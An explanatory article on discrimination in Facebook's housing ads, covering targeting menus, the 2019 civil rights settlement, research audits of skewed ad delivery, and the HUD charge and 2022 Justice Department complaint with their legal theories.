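# Discrimination in Facebook's housing ads: the HUD charge, the 2022 Justice Department settlement and the Variance Reduction System

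## How Facebook's targeting tools let advertisers exclude people, and what the 2019 settlement changed

Facebook makes its money from advertising, and much of what it sells is control over who sees an ad. Starting in 2016, journalists, civil rights groups and then the US government accused the company of breaking the law against housing discrimination through its ad business. The first accusations concerned the menus advertisers used to choose their audience, which let a landlord exclude Black users or parents in a few clicks. Later ones concerned Facebook's own software, which picks who sees an ad from the audience the advertiser has selected. The company, called Meta since 2021, settled with civil rights groups in 2019 and with the Justice Department in 2022. The government's claims never went to trial and remain allegations.

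The Fair Housing Act of 1968, the law at issue, forbids making, printing or publishing an ad for the sale or rental of a home that "indicates any preference, limitation, or discrimination" on a protected ground. The original grounds were race, color, religion and national origin. Congress added sex in 1974, and in 1988 it added disability and familial status, which mostly means having children under 18 at home. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) administers the Act.

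Discrimination in print housing ads is usually in the wording. *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race*, the October 2016 ProPublica article that started the controversy, describes how the New York Times screens for it. After a successful 1989 suit against the paper under the Fair Housing Act, the Times agreed to review its housing ads. Software now rejects phrases like "no kids", and staff review ads with possible code words such as "near churches". This kind of review can't catch an ad that is worded acceptably but uses audience settings to exclude people. A family that never sees an apartment ad has no way of knowing that the landlord excluded them.

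An ad on Facebook reaches people in two steps. In ad targeting, the advertiser uses Facebook's tools to choose who may see the ad. In ad delivery, Facebook uses an automated auction to decide which of those people do see it. *United States of America v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2022), the complaint that opened the U.S. Department of Justice's suit, calls the users who fit the advertiser's choices the eligible audience and those who receive the ad the actual audience. The early tests and lawsuits were almost entirely about targeting.

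### The tools

Advertisers use a program called Ads Manager to choose which users are eligible to see their ads. Until 2019, its drop-down menus let housing advertisers include and exclude users by "demographics, interests or behaviors".

The most notorious categories were the "ethnic affinities", which Facebook renamed "multicultural affinities" in 2017. There were six: African American, Asian American and four Hispanic categories, divided mostly by language. Facebook does not ask users their race. It assigned the labels based on the pages and posts people had liked, and it maintained that an affinity was an interest and not a race. The labels did not always match users' race, which gives that claim some support. According to The Markup, two of the ProPublica journalists behind the first investigation found that Facebook had put them both in the African American category, though neither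 is Black. But a landlord who wants to avoid Black tenants does not need the labels to be fully accurate. The U.S. Department of Justice quotes a Facebook executive who told a panel in March 2016 that the system "knows who is in the African American demographic".

Advertisers could use a toggle button to select all users, men or women. For familial status, they had a long list of ready-made groups, including "New Moms", "Moms of grade school kids" and "parents with toddlers". For religion and disability, they could exclude people whom Facebook had classed as interested in Orthodox Judaism or Sunni Islam, or in wheelchair ramps, service animals or American Sign Language.

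Advertisers could also select audiences by ZIP code. When HUD (2019) announced its own charge against the company, it alleged that they could exclude a neighborhood by drawing a red line around it on a map. The red line recalls redlining, the old name for treating districts differently by race.

For a lookalike audience, the advertiser supplied a "source audience" instead of naming traits. This could be the email addresses of its hundred best customers or the recent visitors to its website. Facebook matched these to user accounts, and a machine-learning program searched for other users who resembled them. The advertiser chose the country and the size of the new audience, from 1% to 10% of the population. The Justice Department alleges that the program compared users' sex, age, religion and ZIP code, among other things. If a landlord's current tenants were mostly white, or mostly childless,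 the tool could reproduce that pattern in the audience for the next vacancy without anyone asking for it.

### What ProPublica bought

In October 2016, ProPublica bought an ad aimed at house hunters that excluded anyone with an African American, Asian American or Hispanic affinity. Facebook approved it 15 minutes after the order. ProPublica later clarified that the ad was placed in Facebook's housing categories but was not for housing, so it was a less clear violation than many readers thought. Facebook said that its policies prohibited discriminatory use of the tools and that exclusion had legitimate uses, such as leaving the Hispanic group out of an English-language campaign to compare it with one in Spanish.

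Egan (2016), Facebook's chief privacy officer, promised in *Improving Enforcement and Promoting Diversity* that the company would build tools to detect ads for housing, jobs and credit and disable ethnic affinity marketing for them. In February 2017, in a second post also titled *Improving Enforcement and Promoting Diversity* (Facebook, 2017), the company said it would reject any such ad that included or excluded the affinity groups. If the ad used any other audience category, the advertiser would have to certify that it was complying with anti-discrimination law.

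In November 2017 ProPublica tested Facebook's promises by buying dozens of rental ads for a fictional apartment, deleting each one as soon as Facebook approved it. One ad repeated the targeting ProPublica had used the year before. Others excluded mothers of high school kids, Jews, Spanish speakers, expats from Argentina and people interested in wheelchair ramps. Under its own rules, Facebook should have rejected the ads with racial exclusions and shown a certification screen for the rest. It approved every ad and never showed the screen. Approval took three minutes or less for every ad except the one that excluded people interested in Islam, which took 22 minutes.

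The reporters could find only two changes to the affinity categories since 2016. Facebook had renamed them and moved them from the "Demographics" menu to "Behaviors". The reporters also bought an ad aimed only at Brooklyn ZIP codes where most residents were non-Hispanic white. The interface outlined the chosen neighborhoods in blue and labeled the audience selection "great".

Facebook blamed a technical failure and pointed out that the system had flagged millions of other ads. This time it also announced that, from December 1, no advertiser could exclude the multicultural affinity groups while the company reviewed the practice (Goldman, 2017, *Statement from Rob Goldman, Vice President, Ad Products*).

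Early in 2018, the National Fair Housing Alliance, a Washington group, and three local fair housing organizations set up fake housing companies to run their own tests of Facebook's ad tools. ProPublica (2018) reported that they could no longer exclude people by race, but could still exclude "soccer moms", parents of teenagers, people interested in a disabled parking permit and people interested in Telemundo, a Spanish-language television network. The certification screen appeared for only some of these purchases. Excluding people interested in Telemundo shut out many of the same people as excluding the Hispanic category had, but a filter for ethnic labels would not catch it.

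HUD's investigators also tested the tool. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, they could exclude women from a housing ad by selecting "men" on the toggle. They could also exclude users in a "Mommy" demographic, users with an African American affinity, and users interested in Islam, Hinduism, Judaism, service animals, special education or the Autistic Self Advocacy Network. Facebook never warned them that the ads would break the law or its own policies. The complaint does not include the dates of these tests, so it is hard to tell which of Facebook's fixes were already in place.

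Tests by journalists, advocates and officials established that the tools permitted discrimination and that the safeguards often failed to stop it. This evidence does not show how many real landlords used the exclusions.

### The lawsuits and the settlement

The first suits came within weeks of ProPublica's first article. ACLU's *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook*, a joint statement by the company and its opponents, lists five legal actions in all:

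- *Mobley v. Facebook* (November 2016), in which people of color challenged race and national origin discrimination in job, housing and credit ads.
- *Riddick v. Facebook* (November 2016), by individuals who alleged discrimination on many grounds in various kinds of ads.
- A charge by the Communications Workers of America, a labor union, and several older workers (January 2018) over age discrimination in job ads.
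- *National Fair Housing Alliance v. Facebook* (March 2018), on housing ads alone.
- *Spees v. Facebook* (September 2018), a charge by the same union and several women over sex discrimination in job ads.

The two charges over job ads went to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination, and the other three cases went to federal courts. Facebook's main defense was that advertisers, not Facebook, chose the audiences. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA v. Facebook. First Amended Complaint* (2018) responded that the lists of people to exclude were content that Facebook had written.

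No court ruled on that argument in these cases because the parties settled all five in March 2019. Washington State had already obtained a separate, narrower agreement in 2018. ProPublica's *Facebook Promises to Bar Advertisers From Targeting Ads by Race or Ethnicity* reported that the agreement gave Facebook 90 days to remove the menus for excluding ethnic groups from several kinds of ads, including housing ads, and cost the company $90,000.

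The 2019 terms went much further. Under the National Fair Housing Alliance and Facebook's *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2019), anyone advertising housing, jobs or credit would have to use a separate version of Ads Manager with a reduced set of tools. The agreement is binding between its parties only for housing ads, but the joint statement commits Facebook to the same rules for all three. In the new version:

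- Advertisers could not target by age, sex or ZIP code.
- Any area chosen around an address or a town had to reach at least 15 miles from its center.
- Facebook removed every category that described a protected group or was "semantically or conceptually related" to one. The categories that survived could serve only to include people.
- The lookalike tool could no longer consider age, sex, relationship status, religious or political views, school, ZIP code or membership of Facebook Groups. It could still use country, region, profession, field of study and most of a user's behavior, such as the pages and apps they used.

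For the third of these rules, the agreement defines a related category as one whose name appears to be associated with a protected group, so the rule could still allow a neutrally named category whose members came disproportionately from one such group.

Facebook had until September 30, 2019 to launch the new version, and until the end of the year to apply the same limits to its other ad-buying tools. It also had to build a page where any user could search all current housing ads, regardless of whom the advertiser had targeted. The fair housing groups won the right to place test ads and to meet with the company every six months, with a written report before each meeting. They could also object to any new targeting category before Facebook added it. All these terms were to last three years from the launch.

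The fair housing groups received $1.95 million in cash and $500,000 in advertising credit. The ACLU of Northern California's *Facebook Agrees to Sweeping Reforms to Curb Discriminatory Ad Targeting Practices* puts the payments in *Mobley* and the two job-ad charges at nearly $3 million. Eidelson and Frier (2019), in *Facebook to Block Discriminatory Ads in 'Historic' Legal Accord*, give a total of about $5 million, which fits these figures if the advertising credit is excluded. The sum was trivial for a company of Facebook's size, and the changes to the product mattered more. Facebook denied any wrongdoing.

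The new rules applied only to ads identified as housing, job or credit ads. Advertisers were supposed to declare these ads, and Facebook's software was supposed to catch any they didn't. ProPublica's *Facebook Ads Can Still Discriminate Against Women and Older Workers* describes another round of tests in November 2019, when reporters bought dozens of housing and job ads without declaring them. The software stopped a few but let through most of the others, including some with the words "Rent this home" and housing ads targeted by age, sex and family status. Facebook said it had only begun to police undeclared ads closely on December 4 and would have caught these after that date.

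### The replacement for lookalike audiences

Facebook called the modified lookalike tool Special Ad Audiences and dropped it in 2022. The idea behind it was that a program without data on people's sex should not be able to sort them by sex.

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether that was so. They drew lists of 10,000 people from New York voter records, which include each voter's sex, and varied the proportion of men from none to all. They uploaded each list as a source audience and had Facebook build two audiences from it, one with the old tool and one with the new. Then they showed both audiences the same bland ad for Google's search engine and took the results from Facebook's own reports.

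Facebook delivered the ad more than 99% to men when the old tool built the audience from the all-male list, and over 95% to men when the new tool did. With the all-female list, delivery was about 96% to women using the old tool and 91% using the new one. Lists made up of a single age group produced similar results.

Men and women differ, on average, in the pages they like and the apps they use, so a program that looks for users with habits similar to those of a source list of men will mostly find men, even without data on users' sex. The same is true of any trait that correlates with enough of the data.

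Race was harder to measure because Facebook does not report it. The researchers used North Carolina voter records, which include race, to check how much each new audience overlapped with large lists of Black and white voters. A Special Ad Audience built from 10,000 Black voters included 62% of the Black list and 12% of the white list, compared with 61% and 16% for the old tool. The replacement was if anything slightly more skewed in that run, but slightly less skewed over twenty repetitions. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the people in these audiences were not on the voter lists and their race is unknown.

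Some real lists skew an ad's audience almost as much as an all-male customer list would. When Sapiezynski and colleagues used a list of Facebook employees as the source for a job ad's audience, 88% of the people who were shown the ad were men, compared with 54% when the source was a list of random Americans.

Facebook had removed the inputs it promised to remove, but the result was still nearly the same. The researchers did not think Facebook had built the new tool badly or broken the settlement. The U.S. Department of Justice later alleged that Facebook employees had acknowledged in 2018, before the settlement, that removing these inputs would barely change the result. Galen Sherwin, a lawyer at the ACLU, told ProPublica that the plaintiffs had also known the settlement would not solve the problem of targeting from "vast troves of user data."

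The settlement also did not require Facebook to change how it delivered ads. Facebook's only obligations on algorithms were to study the potential for unintended bias, including how the modified lookalike tool affected delivery by sex, to discuss its progress with the plaintiffs, and to consider "feasible reforms". Facebook did not have to publish its findings. Because of the new limits on targeting, an advertiser who noticed that a job ad was going mostly to men could no longer correct this by targeting women.

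## How the delivery algorithm skews who sees an ad, and the evidence for it

An advertiser's budget usually runs out before everyone in the eligible audience has seen the ad, so Facebook's software has to choose who sees it, one user and one ad slot at a time.

### The auction

When a user scrolls to a place where an ad could go, Facebook holds an automated auction among all the ads whose eligible audience includes that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks them:

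Total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

Facebook shows the user the ad with the highest total value. The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction of how likely this user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click a link. The quality score rates the ad's content, though the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that it also depends on the user. Advertisers generally set a budget and leave the bidding to Facebook, so its machine learning controls every number in the formula, and the advertiser sees none of them.

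In an invented example, two landlords advertise apartments A and B to the same audience, half of it from group 1 and half from group 2. Both bid $2 per click, and both ads have a quality score worth one cent. Facebook predicts that 3% of group 1 would click on ad A and 2% on ad B, with the rates reversed for group 2.

| | Total value of ad A | Total value of ad B |
|---|---|---|
| User in group 1 | $2 × 3% + $0.01 = $0.07 | $2 × 2% + $0.01 = $0.05 |
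| User in group 2 | $2 × 2% + $0.01 = $0.05 | $2 × 3% + $0.01 = $0.07 |

If no other ads compete, everyone in group 1 sees A and everyone in group 2 sees B. Neither landlord asked for this split, and 2% of each group would have clicked on the ad they never saw. Real auctions produce a less clear-cut split because predictions differ from person to person and many other ads compete. But each auction has only one winner, so a small difference in predicted clicks can turn into a large difference in who sees each ad.

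The predictions come from records of users' past behavior. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Facebook acknowledged in 2018 that race and sex were among the variables its delivery software used. The department also alleges that the records are biased. Before 2019, landlords could use the targeting tools to exclude people, who then couldn't click on the ads because they never received them. The software may treat their lack of clicks as a lack of interest and keep housing ads away from them even after the exclusions have ended. This is plausible, but the department alleged only that it was likely and offered no measurement of it.

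### Price

An ad's audience can also be skewed for reasons other than predicted clicks. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran a Facebook ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and math in 191 countries, always targeting both men and women. Facebook showed it to over 20% more men than women.

Women who saw the ad were more likely than men to click on it, so a lack of interest does not explain why fewer women saw it. The gap was not due to a shortage of women on the platform either, and it was unrelated to a country's record on women's education, employment or equality.

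The explanation that fit was price, since advertisers pay more to reach women, especially younger women, perhaps because women control much of household spending. The careers ad had a maximum bid of 20 cents a click in most countries, so it tended to lose the auctions for women to companies selling other things. Lambrecht and Tucker found the same imbalance on three other ad platforms. They also tried the obvious remedy of running separate campaigns for men and women, but the platform refused the ads because federal law does not allow a job ad aimed at only one sex.

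*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) tested whether price could explain skewed delivery by running the same ad at daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% men at very low budgets and under 45% men at high ones. So competition from other advertisers can skew delivery regardless of the ad's content, and an advertiser with a small budget may miss the people who are expensive to reach.

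### Paired ads

To test whether Facebook's predictions also skew delivery, Ali and colleagues had to hold competition constant. They ran two or more ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and changed only the content. If fewer women were online that day, or other advertisers were bidding more for them, all the ads would be affected alike. They therefore compared the audiences of ads run together, because a single ad that reached 60% men would prove little by itself.

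In the researchers' first pair of ads, the one for bodybuilding reached an audience of over 75% men on average, and the one for cosmetics reached over 90% women. The researchers then removed the ads' content and added it back one part at a time. With only a link and a blank picture, the audience was 48% men for the bodybuilding ad and 40% men for the cosmetics ad. Headlines and text made little difference, but adding the picture brought back the full gap. When the researchers swapped the pictures about six and a half hours into a run, the gender makeup of the two audiences reversed within an hour. Men's and women's click rates had not noticeably changed.

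This suggested that Facebook's software was analyzing the pictures rather than relying on who clicked. To check, the researchers took five photos that would stereotypically interest men and five that would interest women, and made a copy of each that was 98% transparent. People saw a white square, but the file still contained the image data. When the researchers targeted all US adults, men made up about 58% of the audience for the "male" photos and about 44% for the "female" ones, and the audiences for the invisible copies did not differ significantly from those for the visible originals.

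Users saw identical white squares, so their responses to these ads can't explain the gap. The researchers called the result strong evidence that the image software existed, though they did not know how it worked. The test doesn't show whether the predictions were accurate. Men may click more on such pictures, and Facebook may have learned that from earlier ads.

*Into the Unknown* (2026) summarizes this research and lists three core causes of skewed delivery: prediction, competition, and differences in how often groups engage with ads in general.

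Race was harder to measure because Facebook reports the region where people saw an ad but not their race. Ali and colleagues used North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, to build an audience of white voters from the Raleigh and Wilmington regions and Black voters from Charlotte, Greensboro and other regions. They could then count a viewer in Raleigh as white and a viewer in Charlotte as Black. They discarded the deliveries outside the chosen regions, about 10% of the total. They also built an audience with the races and regions reversed, so that a local preference for cheap houses, for example, would not be mistaken for a racial difference.

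They used this method to advertise eleven kinds of job, with five different pictures for each. The audience for lumber job ads was 90% men and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% women, and for taxi driver ads it was 75% Black. Most of the differences between jobs remained statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. But the job ads did not use the reversed audience, so regional differences could account for part of the racial gaps.

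The housing ads did use it. They linked to real North Carolina listings for cheap and luxury homes, some for rent and some for sale. The estimated share of white users ranged from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses for sale. The audiences differed little by sex. An ad linking to Google, run at the same time, also reached a mostly Black audience, much like the luxury rentals. The evidence of skew is therefore the 22-point spread between housing ads, not the 27% itself. The results also don't fit a simple pattern of Facebook showing expensive homes to white people.

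Ali and colleagues were confident that Facebook's handling of the content had produced these gaps, but they could not tell which features of the housing ads mattered. They also could not tell how Facebook delivers housing ads in general, since they had written the ads in the study themselves. They did not claim that every skew is wrong. In the same study, an ad for a list of country albums reached an audience that was 80% white, while the audience for one listing hip-hop albums was 13% white. They accepted that this difference could be the system working as intended.

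### The Justice Department's tests

The U.S. Department of Justice tested ads for real homes in two adjacent towns in the Southern District of New York, the federal court district that includes Manhattan, the Bronx and some suburbs to the north. More than 60% of one town's residents were Black, and more than 90% of the other's were white. House prices in the two towns also differed.

The department randomly selected ads for single-family homes in both towns and placed more than 150 of them. It aimed them at equal numbers of Black and white users who were similar in income, sex and age and who lived near the towns but not in them. Facebook delivered the ads more than 80,000 times. According to the complaint, ads for homes in the mostly white town went disproportionately to white users, and ads for homes in the mostly Black town to Black users.

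This answers several objections to the earlier housing test. There were many ads, and they were for actual homes. Matching users on income makes it hard to argue that Facebook was only sorting people by what they could afford. A higher price for reaching one race can't explain the steering either, because it would have pushed both towns' ads the same way, and the steering went in both directions.

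The department also says further tests, which it did not describe, showed that the disparities did not come from users' "specific, expressed interest" in living in one of the towns. Users may have preferences they never expressed, so these tests don't rule out personal interest entirely. Similar tests outside the district controlled for sex, age and income and also found statistically significant racial disparities.

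The biggest gap in this evidence is that the complaint gives no effect size. The department called the steering "substantial and highly statistically significant" but published no percentages. With this much data, even a small difference can be statistically significant. If the 80,000 deliveries were split evenly between the towns and each counted as an independent observation, a difference of one percentage point would pass the usual test. The claim that the steering was large therefore rests mostly on the department's word "substantial", and no court ever examined the figures behind it.

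### Qualifications and colleges

For job ads there is another possible defense, which is that Facebook shows a job to the people qualified to do it. If more men than women in an audience have worked in logging, a skewed lumber ad might reflect that. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, dealt with this by pairing jobs that need the same skills at employers whose workforces differ by sex:

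- Delivery drivers for Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, and for Instacart, a grocery service where more than half were women.
- Software engineers at Nvidia and at Netflix, which had a larger share of women in technical jobs.
- Sales staff at a car dealership and at a jeweler. Nationally, women held about 18% of such jobs at car dealers and 62% at jewelry stores.

The researchers ran each pair of job ads three times on Facebook, with neutral pictures and wording, and asked Facebook to show the ads to users likely to act on them. In all nine runs, Facebook showed the ad from the employer or industry with more women to an audience with a higher proportion of women. Qualifications can't explain the difference, because anyone qualified to deliver pizza is also qualified to deliver groceries.

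The researchers then changed the advertiser's objective to "reach", which tells Facebook to show the ad to as many people as possible. The gaps shrank but were still significant in seven of the nine runs. Asking for clicks or applications may make the skew worse, but the skew also occurs when advertisers don't ask for them.

On LinkedIn, the same pairs showed no significant skew in eight of nine runs, and the ninth skewed in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. This suggests that skewed delivery is not inevitable on an advertising platform. The LinkedIn result is weaker evidence than the Facebook one because some of the samples were small and Imana and colleagues had to infer sex from users' counties. LinkedIn withheld the county for roughly a third or more of recipients in the runs for which they reported a breakdown.

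The job audit does not rule out users' own interests as a cause of the skew. Women might prefer to work for Instacart, and Facebook's software might have detected that preference. Even so, the software would be choosing which ads to show an individual woman based on what other women tend to click on.

In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann used the same approach to study race. In the United States, Black students make up 25% of enrollment at for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones that also offered online degrees and were not very selective. They used voter records and regions to identify race, as in the 2019 study, and repeated each test with the regions reversed.

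With neutral pictures, the for-profit college's ad had an audience with a higher proportion of Black users in all six tests, and the difference was significant in five. The gaps were larger when the researchers used pictures from the colleges' own ads, which included students' faces, rising in one pair from 7 percentage points to 11. They also tested three colleges that had faced legal scrutiny over their recruitment or marketing. The audience for an ad for one of them, DeVry University, was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State University.

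The design rules out competition, time of day and region as explanations for the skew, and it reduces the role of academic qualifications. It can't fully separate Facebook's predictions from differences between the colleges. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that users may know one college's name better or have family ties to it. They tried to limit this by avoiding elite colleges and by targeting a large random sample of people away from the colleges' locations.

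### Errors in inferred race

Few US states put race in their public voter records, so researchers studying other states have to estimate it. A common method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and place of residence. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) applied BISG to a sample of 100,000 North Carolina voters. When they assigned people a race if BISG gave it a probability above 50%, about 47% of those labeled Black were actually white.

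The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, errors in the race labels can't create a false skew in a paired-ad test. If Facebook delivers both ads without regard to race, the errors affect the two audiences equally, and the measured difference is still zero. If there is a real skew, the errors make it look smaller.

Suppose one ad reaches 8.7% of Black users and 11.3% of white users, while the other reaches 10% of each. If the two groups are the same size and every user's race is labeled correctly, the first audience is 43.5% Black and the second is 50%, a gap of 6.5 points. Now suppose a fifth of the people in each labeled group belong to the other group (an invented error rate). The first audience then appears to be 46.1% Black, and the gap shrinks to 3.9 points. In a small test, a gap of that size could be mistaken for chance.

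The proof assumes that delivery depends on people's true race and not on the causes of the labeling errors, such as living in a mostly white neighborhood. If that assumption is wrong, the errors could affect the results differently. The 2019 housing test and the education audit avoid most of this problem because they used voters' self-reported race. The U.S. Department of Justice did not explain in its complaint how it identified the race of users in its tests.

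## Whether the platform is liable: the HUD charge, the Justice Department's complaint and later cases

To hold Facebook liable under the Fair Housing Act, the government had to show more than a skewed audience. It had to show that Facebook, and not only the landlords who bought the ads, had done something the Act forbids.

On August 13, 2018, a HUD official filed an administrative complaint against Facebook. HUD investigated and issued a charge on March 28, 2019, nine days after Facebook and the civil rights groups announced their settlement. A charge is a formal accusation that HUD makes when it finds "reasonable cause" to believe that someone has violated the Fair Housing Act. A HUD administrative law judge hears the case unless one side asks for a federal court. Facebook asked for one on April 16, 2019, which sent the case to the Justice Department. The company agreed to extend the deadline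 for a suit to June 21, 2022. The department sued and settled with Meta that day, so no court ruled on its theory of liability.

### What HUD said about delivery

In its *Charge of Discrimination*, HUD treated ad delivery as a separate phase from targeting and alleged that Facebook "alone" controlled it. HUD alleged that Facebook's predictions used data about the user, the user's friends and other people Facebook considered similar. According to HUD, the predictions also took account of sex and of "close proxies" for the other protected traits, such as the pages people visit, the apps they have, their purchases and where they go during the day.

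HUD also alleged that even when an advertiser wanted a broad audience, Facebook would not show the ad to groups its software predicted were unlikely to engage with it. If the advertiser then targeted a missing group, HUD said, Facebook might still not deliver the ad to that group, or might not deliver it at all. HUD objected to the role of price as well, quoting Facebook's explanation on a help page that when men were cheaper to reach than women, "we'd automatically spend more" of the budget on men.

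HUD said that sorting users by the pages they like inevitably recreates groups defined by race, sex and other protected traits, so the software would "function just like an advertiser who intentionally targets or excludes users". HUD alleged that some housing ads had gone to tens of thousands of users who were nearly all men or nearly all women, but it published no tests to support this.

Facebook said it was surprised by the charge because it had been working with HUD on the problem. It said the talks failed because HUD demanded sensitive information, including user data, without adequate safeguards. In its defense, Facebook cited changes to ad targeting, which did not address the allegations about ad delivery.

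### The provisions

HUD and the Justice Department relied on different parts of section 804 of the Act.

| Section | What it forbids, on protected grounds | HUD charge | Justice Department complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 804(a) | Refusing to sell or rent a home, or otherwise making it unavailable | Yes | Yes |
| 804(b) | Discriminating in the terms of a sale or rental, or in related services | Yes | No |
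| 804(c) | Publishing a housing ad that indicates a preference or limitation | Yes | Yes |
| 804(d) | Telling someone that an available home is not available | No | Yes |
| 804(f) | Denying housing or offering worse terms because of disability | Yes | Yes |

None of these provisions fits ad delivery perfectly. Under 804(a), the government would have had to show that withholding an ad can make a home "unavailable", even though the user might find the same home on another website. The closest precedent is steering, in which a real estate agent shows white and Black buyers homes in different neighborhoods. An agent can break the law this way without refusing to sell anyone a home.

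Section 804(c), which bans housing ads that indicate a discriminatory preference, fits the old targeting menus better than it fits delivery. A landlord who excluded mothers had expressed a preference, if only in the audience settings. But delivery can be discriminatory even when an ad's wording and settings are neutral. To cover delivery, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2022) cited a HUD regulation against choosing "media or locations" for ads that deny part of the market information about housing. A court could have decided that the regulation went further than the statute.

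The claim under 804(d) looks even weaker, because Facebook never told anyone that a home was taken. The department again relied on a regulation, this time one that prohibits limiting information about available homes "by word or conduct".

HUD accused Facebook of requiring different prices for housing ads based on protected characteristics, but the Justice Department did not include that allegation in its suit. It quoted the same regulation as HUD but left out the words about prices.

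### Disparate treatment

Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination. The department alleged that Facebook knowingly gave its software data about protected traits and designed it to use whatever predicted engagement. The department did not allege that Facebook's engineers wanted to keep Black users away from housing.

Users told Facebook some of their protected traits directly. They had to state their sex or preferred pronoun to open an account, and many volunteered their religion or family details. The U.S. Department of Justice pointed to other data that came close to revealing such traits, including membership of Facebook Groups with names like "Single Black Mothers" and the skin tone and hair that users chose for their cartoon avatars.

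A company can discriminate intentionally without ill will. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a battery maker had discriminated by sex when it barred fertile women from jobs involving lead, although its stated aim was to protect fetuses. If Facebook's software used sex as an input when it delivered housing ads, the department could have made a similar argument.

Intent is harder to prove when the software used proxies for protected traits. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that discriminatory intent means acting "because of" the effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it. Facebook could have said that it used page likes because they predicted clicks, in spite of their correlation with race. The department said the delivery software intentionally discriminated in five ways, but three were failures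 to act: not blocking the use of protected traits, not correcting the results, and not cleaning up old data. These failures look more like negligence than intent unless the company knew what the effects would be.

The department's complaint alleged that Facebook recognized in 2018 that its use of the delivery algorithms "involved disparate treatment". That would have been damaging at trial, but the department did not quote the underlying document or identify who wrote it, so the words could be a considered conclusion or one employee's worry.

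The case that Facebook discriminated intentionally was stronger for ad targeting. Facebook had written the targeting categories itself, and it kept approving discriminatory test ads after journalists had publicized earlier ones. The department called this deliberate indifference to discrimination by advertisers.

### Disparate impact

A disparate-impact claim does not require intent. HUD adopted a three-step test for such claims in 2013:

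1. The plaintiff must prove that a practice caused, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect.
2. The defendant must then prove that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest.
3. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that a less discriminatory practice would serve that interest.

HUD issued a different rule in 2020, but a federal court in Massachusetts blocked it before it took effect (HUD, 2026). The 2013 test was therefore still in force when the Justice Department sued.

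At the first step, the department could use its tests in two New York towns and elsewhere as evidence. It claimed that ad delivery had a disparate effect by "at least" race, and that the lookalike tools had one by "at least" sex. The Supreme Court had held in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that a statistical disparity is not enough and that the plaintiff must identify the policy that caused it. The department could point to a specific practice, Facebook's use of predictions to choose an audience, but it never published the size of the disparity.

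Facebook's usual defense, that advertisers choose the audience, would not have helped much against tests that targeted a racially balanced audience. Facebook could instead have blamed users, arguing that its software only reflects what different people want to see. But as with job ads, the software also predicts a person's interests from what similar people click on.

Relevance would have been Facebook's main justification at the second step. Users prefer ads that interest them, and a landlord with a small budget does not want to pay for ads that people ignore. Facebook also had a lot of money at stake, with advertising revenue of about $114.9 billion in 2021. A court might well have accepted relevance as a legitimate interest. It is less clear that Facebook needed this particular way of predicting relevance, and the company would have had the burden of proving that it did.

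Relevance is a much weaker defense to disparate treatment than to disparate impact. A real estate agent cannot justify showing Black clients only homes in Black neighborhoods by saying that most earlier Black clients bought there.

At the third step, the Justice Department said that Facebook could earn revenue and provide relevant ads by less discriminatory means, but did not describe a working alternative. It criticized Facebook for putting too few limits on the data its algorithms used and for failing to correct their results. Experience with Special Ad Audiences suggests that limiting the data would have achieved little. Correcting the results was more promising, and in the settlement Meta agreed to try it.

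### Segregation

Under the 2013 rule, a practice can also have a discriminatory effect if it "creates, increases, reinforces, or perpetuates segregated housing patterns". If Facebook showed Black and white users the same number of housing ads but sent each group the ads for neighborhoods where it already predominated, the software could still help keep those neighborhoods segregated.

The department's two-town test suited this theory well, because the steering went in both directions. But the department measured only who saw which homes, not who visited, applied for or moved into them. It would have had to argue that segregation was a predictable result, as the rule allows. Facebook could have replied that its ads are only one of many ways people find homes.

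The theory had support in case law as well as in HUD's rule. The federal appeals court for New York had accepted segregation as a form of discriminatory effect in *Huntington Branch, NAACP v. Town of Huntington* (1988).

### Section 230

Facebook also had a defense that most landlords and newspapers lack. Under Section 230, passed in 1996, an online service cannot be treated as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. Facebook could argue that landlords write the ads and that deciding who sees them is part of publishing. The opposing argument is that the claim concerns Facebook's own selection of people by race or sex, and would be the same even if nothing in the ads themselves was discriminatory.

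An important precedent is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The website required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to match them with potential roommates. The court held that Section 230 did not protect these practices, because the site had helped to develop the allegedly unlawful content. The site won on other grounds in 2012, when the court held that the Fair Housing Act does not cover the choice of a roommate.

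The Ninth Circuit applied the same reasoning to Facebook in *Vargas v. Facebook* (2023). Rosemarie Vargas and other users alleged that Facebook's targeting tools had kept housing ads from them. The appeals court revived the case after a lower court had dismissed it, treating Facebook as a co-developer of content and not merely a publisher. The decision concerned tools that advertisers used. It is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts.

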